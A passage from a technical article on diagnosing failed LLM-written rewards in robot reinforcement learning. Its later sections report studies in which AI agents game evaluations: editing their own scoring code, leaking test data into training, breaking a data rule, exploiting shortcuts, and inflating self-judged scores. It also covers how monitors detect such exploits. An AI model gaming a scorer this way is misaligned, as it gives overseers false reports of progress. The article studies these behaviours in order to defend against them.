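No reward can fall into both groups, so 31.6% of Eureka's rewards failed in one of these ways. At that rate, a search over 80 rewards would use about 25 policy-training runs on failed rewards. A search that keeps the best reward from each round will usually discard them, so they mainly waste computation, unless most of the candidates for one task fail together. The percentages are only a rough guide, because the paper doesn't give the number of rewards or the thresholds that separated the groups.

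### Training that never gets going

In one of the 20 tasks, the hands must grip a pot by its handles and lift it to a set position. One reward included the pot's upward speed, which is a very noisy signal when fingers keep bumping into the pot.

Suppose the simulator takes 60 steps per second. A steady lift of 20 centimetres in two seconds moves the pot at 0.1 metres per second. A finger that knocks the pot up by 2 millimetres in a single step gives it an upward speed of 0.12 metres per second, followed by about −0.12 when the pot drops back. The speed component therefore gives larger rewards and penalties for accidental knocks than for a real lift, and nothing for holding the pot at its target. In the published curves, reward and success both stayed near zero with the speed component, and training worked without it.

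A flat curve can also come from poor observations or a bad learning rate, so plotting each reward component step by step over a single attempt is more informative. If a component swings back and forth by much more than it changes over the whole attempt, it is probably mostly noise, and retraining without it can test this. For the pot, rewarding height instead of speed would give a steadier signal and also reward holding the pot up.

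### High reward without success

In another task, the policy had to open a pair of scissors. A generated reward included a component for the scissors being open, and the policy learned to hold them slightly open and collect that reward without finishing the task.

Holding the scissors slightly open may be the best policy under the reward, depending on details that are easy to overlook, such as whether success ends the attempt. Suppose the reward component gives 0.2 per step when the scissors are slightly open and 1 per step when they are fully open, and an attempt lasts up to 500 steps. If success ends the attempt, holding the scissors slightly open earns about 100 in total, while opening them fully within 50 steps earns at most 50, so the reward favours the wrong behaviour. If the attempt continues after success, opening them fully within 50 steps earns more than 450, so the reward favours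 the right behaviour and training has not found it.

These two cases need different repairs, but their training curves look the same. An engineer can tell them apart by comparing the total reward for a successful attempt, from an earlier policy or a scripted one, with the total for the current policy's behavior. If the successful attempt earns less, the reward needs changing. It could reward only progress beyond the widest opening so far in that attempt, or add a completion bonus large enough to outweigh the reward for waiting, which in this example means more than 100. If the successful attempt earns more, the policy needs help with exploration, such as a reward component for gripping both handles.

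### Filtering components by learned causal links

Yang and colleagues attribute both failures to components that seem relevant to a task but don't cause success. Their remedy, CRWM, learns from training data which components affect the task score and prompts the designer model to leave out the rest.

1. Eureka and URDP wrote about 140 rewards for 14 of the tasks. The researchers gave matching components a common name, so "pot position" and "scissors position" both became "object position".
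2. They tried 30 sets of weights for each reward and trained a policy with each set, a total of 4,200 runs. In one example, raising the weight on grasping from 0.15 to 0.5, with the other weights unchanged, raised the task score from 0.19 to 0.42.
3. LimiX, a model trained to find causal relationships in data, estimated the strength of each link between components and from components to the task score.
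4. A second program corrected these estimates using step-by-step records from the same runs.
5. For a new task, the designer model receives the links as a list and must give a weight of zero to any component with no path to the task score.

The fourth step minimises

prediction error + λh(M) + γ‖C ⊙ (M − M₀)‖².

M holds the corrected link strengths, M₀ holds LimiX's estimates, and C holds a confidence between 0 and 1 for each link. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The first term measures how well the links predict the next step, with a separate adjustment for brief events such as collisions. The function h is zero when the links contain no loops. The last term keeps M close to M₀. With γ = 1, moving a link by 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.25 at full confidence but only 0.01 at a confidence of 0.2. The confidence is the size of LimiX's estimate relative to its largest estimate, so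 a large estimate is hard to correct even if it is wrong.

On the six tasks left out of this process, the resulting rewards produced an average success rate of 85%. When the designer model instead guessed the causal links from the task description, the rate was 9%. This is good evidence that measured links are much more useful than guessed ones. It also means asking a designer model which components matter is a poor way to find irrelevant ones.

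The evidence that CRWM prevents the two failures is much weaker. Yang and colleagues counted failures for Eureka and URDP but not for their own rewards, for which they show example curves where reward and success rise together. The average success rate doesn't show how often CRWM's rewards fail, because CRWM still generates 16 candidates for each new task, and some may fail even if the best one works. In a fair test, raters would classify all the candidates from all three methods by the same rule, without knowing which method produced each one.

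The causal explanation doesn't fit the examples very well either. Opening the scissors is the whole task, so that component is relevant. The problem is how the reward uses it, which a single link strength can't express. A larger weight also isn't always better. In the same example data, the task score rose from 0.42 to 0.46 when the weight on position increased from 0.2 to 0.5, then fell to 0.38 when the weight reached 0.8, though each figure comes from a single run.

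Yang and colleagues also tested the rewards on recordings of a real robot under human control. CRWM's rewards ranked a successful attempt above a failed one in 96.5% of pairs, compared with 53.9% for rewards written without the links. But this test compares average reward per step, so, like CARD's ranking check, it can fail to detect a reward that encourages waiting.

CRWM makes sense only for a large family of similar tasks. Eureka needed 64 more runs per task than CRWM (four more rounds of 16 rewards), so CRWM would need about 66 new tasks to save as many runs as the 4,200 it uses in preparation. For a single task, it is far simpler to take the best reward and retrain with each component removed in turn, which takes 12 runs for six components with two seeds each.

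### When the designer model draws the wrong lesson

A designer model may keep adjusting numbers when the reward needs a different structure. New coefficients were enough to fix the kettle reward, so this is a failure only if the task score has stopped improving. It is easy to detect by removing the numbers from two versions of the code and comparing what remains. If several rounds differ only in their numbers, an ordinary optimizer can tune them, as in URDP, and the designer model can write a new structure. URDP's failure rates were lower, which is consistent with this division of work helping but doesn't prove that it did.

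The designer model may also explain a difference that is only noise. Suppose two rewards are equally good and each measured score has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. The two scores will differ by at least 0.10 about 48% of the time, and a model that sees one run of each will usually find a plausible reason in the component curves. Searches that train one policy per candidate are clearly exposed to this error, though none of these studies measured how often it leads to a bad revision. Explanations that contradict each other from one round to the next are a warning sign.

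The direct test is to retrain with both rewards on new seeds. It also helps to include the usual variation between seeds in the prompt and to ask for a prediction with every diagnosis. If the diagnosis is that the grasping component is too small, for example, the robot should grasp more often after the revision. If the task score rises but grasping doesn't, the diagnosis was probably wrong.

In long searches, the model may also lose access to earlier results and instructions because they are no longer in its context, the text it can read. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours and one graphics card to improve a small language model on a chosen benchmark. After two and a half hours, one agent noted that the rules prohibited a certain source of training data. At about seven hours, after several failed attempts, it used that source. Rank and colleagues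 think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context.

They suspect the same cause explains why GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored lower with high reasoning effort than with medium (17.2% and 19.7%), since the longer reasoning forced it to compress its history more often. But GPT-5.3 Codex did better with high effort, so this explanation is uncertain. In reward searches, the usual signs of forgetting are a repeated mistake or the loss of a component that worked. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that four turns of history helped, and a searchable log can cover the whole search. Essential rules should appear in every prompt, and file permissions should enforce them where possible.

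Sometimes the designer model correctly follows instructions that are wrong. The BIRD researchers found inaccurate task descriptions during their work. In the task list of *Causal Reward World Models*, several door tasks have descriptions that contradict their names. "DoorCloseInward" is described as opening a closed door, and "DoorOpenInward" as closing an open one. A designer model that relied on whichever was wrong, the name or the description, would write a reward for the opposite of the task.

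If the task description and the success check don't match, policies may do exactly what the description asks and still get a task score of zero under every candidate reward. A person can catch this before the search by placing the simulated objects in the finished position the description gives and running the success check. If the check fails, either the description or the check needs correcting.

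### In-context reward hacking

A search favors whatever its scorer rewards, including what the scorer rewards by mistake, as the humanoid that hopped backwards showed. This can happen even when no model is being trained. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studied it with 23 college application essays. One language model acted as both judge and author. In each of five rounds, it rated an essay from 1 to 10, suggested improvements, and rewrote the essay using them. People with a background in the humanities then rated every version without seeing the earlier ones.

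With GPT-3.5, the judge's ratings rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Pan and colleagues use the term "in-context reward hacking" for cases where the judge's score rises while quality, as rated by people, stays the same or falls. The model's weights never change, so the pressure comes only from the feedback and earlier versions in the prompt.

A second copy of the judge, which saw one essay at a time with no history, gave ratings close to the human ones. The inflated scores therefore came from the repeated exchange, not from using a language model as a judge alone. The gap between the original judge's ratings and the human ones was clear when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Judge and human ratings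 both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. The gap was smaller with GPT-4.

This is relevant to systems like RDA, in which one model designs the reward and also judges the policy. The comparison is loose, because RDA's judge sees new recordings of a trained policy, whereas the judge in the essay study read text by the same model. Pan and colleagues also used models that are now old. Still, an easy test is to shuffle recordings from early and late rounds and have a judge with no history of the run rate them. If the late policies don't score higher, the apparent progress came from the original judge. A different model or a person is a better choice for this than a fresh copy of the same model, which has the same blind spots.

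### Agents that exploit the evaluation

A designer model working as an agent with access to files and commands has more ways to raise a score than one that only writes reward code. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) cites observations from 2025 of frontier models altering evaluation code. Most of the newer evidence comes from agents that tune language models or ordinary prediction models, but they follow the same loop as a reward search, in which the agent changes something, a program scores the result, and the agent tries again.

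In *PostTrainBench*, a language model audited the runs and flagged 23 cases, across five agents, in which test material had influenced training. In another run, an agent submitted a model that someone else had already tuned. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score (23.2%) and the most flags (12 in 84 runs). Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding exploits. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags, so capability alone doesn't explain the difference.

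Prasad and colleagues gave seven agents three prediction tasks. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the public test score but didn't work on hidden test data. Model judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. A warning in the prompt lowered the rate from 60.2% to 54.0%, but most of that drop came from GPT-5.4, and the rate rose with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference. These rates don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because the researchers built the tasks around a tempting shortcut.

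Explicit rules may work better in other settings. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary experiments in which agents rarely gamed the score when the instructions clearly prohibited it. The two studies used different agents and tasks, so a rule is worth including but isn't a reliable safeguard on its own.

Reading the logs isn't fully reliable either. Li, Jin and colleagues tested whether models could find the exploits in 169 transcripts of agents doing machine-learning research. The researchers had inserted most of the exploits themselves, so they knew where those were. A typical transcript contained 264 commands, only one of which was part of the exploit. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of exploits it found with the share of its flags that were correct.

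Scores on the hidden test set were a much clearer sign. On the two *BAITBENCH* tasks where agents predicted a number, the median gap between public and hidden error was 1.005 for runs classified as reward hacking and 0.012 for the rest. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this difference doesn't independently confirm their verdicts. But a gap that large shows the reported gain isn't real, whatever the agent intended.

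### Why the scorer belongs outside the agent's reach

If an agent can edit the code that computes the task score, a higher score may come from a better policy or from a change to the scorer. The search keeps the candidate either way, and if the gain is false, it misleads later rounds.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how often agents changed their own scoring code, using two small open models. When the code was in their workspace, the agents changed it in half of the runs, although nobody had told them to. When a clean copy outside the workspace computed the score, the changes had no effect, but runs took about 25% to 31% longer. The study pooled two types of agent, so the one-half figure may hide a large difference between them.

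Scoring code and test data need separate protection. In scripted attacks, an external scorer still left the data open to misuse, and blocking access to the data still left the scoring code open to changes. Using the two protections together stopped both kinds of attack.

A reward search can apply the same principle as follows.

1. The scoring code and the final test seeds stay in a place that the agent can neither read nor change.
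2. The agent submits reward code or settings, and a separate program trains the policy.
3. The scorer loads the policy into a fresh copy of the simulator, without the candidate reward.
4. It writes the result to a log that the agent can read but not edit.

ARBO already keeps its evaluator and log separate in this way. The third step matters because reward code runs inside the simulator during training and could change the simulator's state, even by accident. BIRD addresses part of this risk before training by rejecting code that uses forbidden commands and running the rest for one step.

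An agent can exploit a scorer even if it can't edit it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes Claude agents that improved a method for training a strong model with a weaker one, closing 97% of a performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers. The agents submitted their predictions to a remote scorer, but Anthropic reports that they still found ways to game the score. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten over hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their attempts and used the same exploits. The final test therefore needs data that gave the agents no feedback during the search.

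*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts exploits by what they take advantage of: surface features of an answer, shortcuts in reasoning, weaknesses of the judge, or the surrounding tools, logs and tests. Restricting write access helps mainly against the last group.

### Symptoms, causes and repairs

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
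| Reward and task score both stay near zero | Noisy or weak reward; poor observations or settings | Plot each component over one attempt; try a very different reward | Replace the noisy component; if every reward fails, change the observations or settings |
| Reward is high, but the task score is flat | The policy earns more by not finishing, or hasn't found success | Compare its total reward with that of a successful attempt | If success earns less, reward only new progress or raise the completion bonus; if more, help exploration |
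| The reward gets longer but works no better | Irrelevant components | Retrain without one component at a time | Delete those that make no difference |
| Only the numbers change, and the score is flat | The structure is unsuitable | Compare versions of the code with the numbers removed | Ask for a new structure; leave the numbers to an optimizer |
| Diagnoses contradict each other | Random variation between runs | Retrain both rewards with new seeds | Put the usual variation in the prompt; ignore smaller differences |
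| An old mistake returns, or the agent breaks a rule | The information is no longer in the prompt | Check what the model could read at that point | Repeat key rules; keep a searchable log; enforce rules with permissions |
| The policy does what the text says but scores zero | The description and the success check disagree | Run the check on a finished state set up by hand | Correct the text or the check |
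| The judge's ratings rise, but recordings look no better | In-context reward hacking or a blind spot | Have a judge with no history rate early and late recordings in random order | Use a different judge and regular human checks |
| The winner does worse with new seeds | A lucky run or overfitting | Retrain the top few candidates | Choose the winner from the new results |
| The score rises only on tests that give feedback | Leaked test data or overfitting to the feedback | Score on hidden tests; check which data training used | Block access to test data; keep a final test that gives no feedback |
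| A clean copy of the scorer gives a lower score | Someone or something changed the scoring code | Compare the code with the original | Remove write access; rescore every affected candidate |
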